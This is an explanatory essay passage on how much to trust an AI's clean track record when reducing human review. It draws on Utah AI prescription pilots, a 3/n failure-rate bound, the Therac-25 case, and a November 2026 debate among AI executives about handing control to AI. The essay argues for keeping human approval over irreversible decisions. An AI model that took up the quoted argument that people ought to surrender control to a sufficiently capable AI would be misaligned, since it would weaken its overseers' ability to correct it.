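Another compromise is for a person to approve everything at first and review less as good results accumulate. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe topical acne treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says the pilot will last a year.

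An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

A short calculation gives the value of a clean record. If each case goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound, because any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a good record. For small p, the answer is about 3/n:

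| Cases without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

After 100 good results, as many as 3 in 100 acne prescriptions could still be wrong. That may be acceptable if a wrong choice means a rash and another appointment.

The calculation counts a failure that nobody notices as a success. If reviewers recognise only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after 100 cases with no recognised failures is about 30 percent instead of 3 percent. Indirect harm is especially easy to miss, so a clean record is weakest as evidence about the harms that hazard analysis is meant to find.

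A track record is nearly useless for judging the risk of rare harm. To show from experience alone that the yearly risk of all 12 hospitals running out is below 0.0045, the hospitals would need almost 670 years without such a shortage. They would learn very little from a single year without one, since the chance of such a year is about 96 percent even under the agent's plan.

If a harm is irreversible, it has to be caught before the first failure. A doctor who finds a bad acne prescription in the weekly sample can tell the patient to stop the treatment, but if a supplier has closed its production line or an antibiotic has stopped working, the hospitals cannot undo the loss by going back to approving every plan.

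A record also does not carry over to a different system or job. The Therac-20's long safe record was little evidence that the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's interlocks, was safe. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, who warns that one permission for medical AI quickly leads to many more than people had planned. By then, Utah had allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The count should start again whenever the developer replaces the model or the agent takes on a new kind of plan.

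The hospitals could safely loosen their oversight of ordinary weekly orders, because these are frequent and similar, and mistakes in them show up quickly and are easy to correct. A person should still approve every plan that drops a supplier, however good the agent's record is.

### The November 2026 dispute

AI executives argued in public that month about how much authority people should give up to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some at Anthropic believe that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that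 people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. But in a reply quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it finish a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the executives' stated positions are closer than their argument suggests. The comparison with cars is persuasive where accidents are common enough to be counted, but it does not help with a plan whose worst outcome might occur once in decades. Amodei's distinction is useful for the hospitals, because placing an order is a task, while deciding whose losses matter and how much risk patients should bear is a form of governing.
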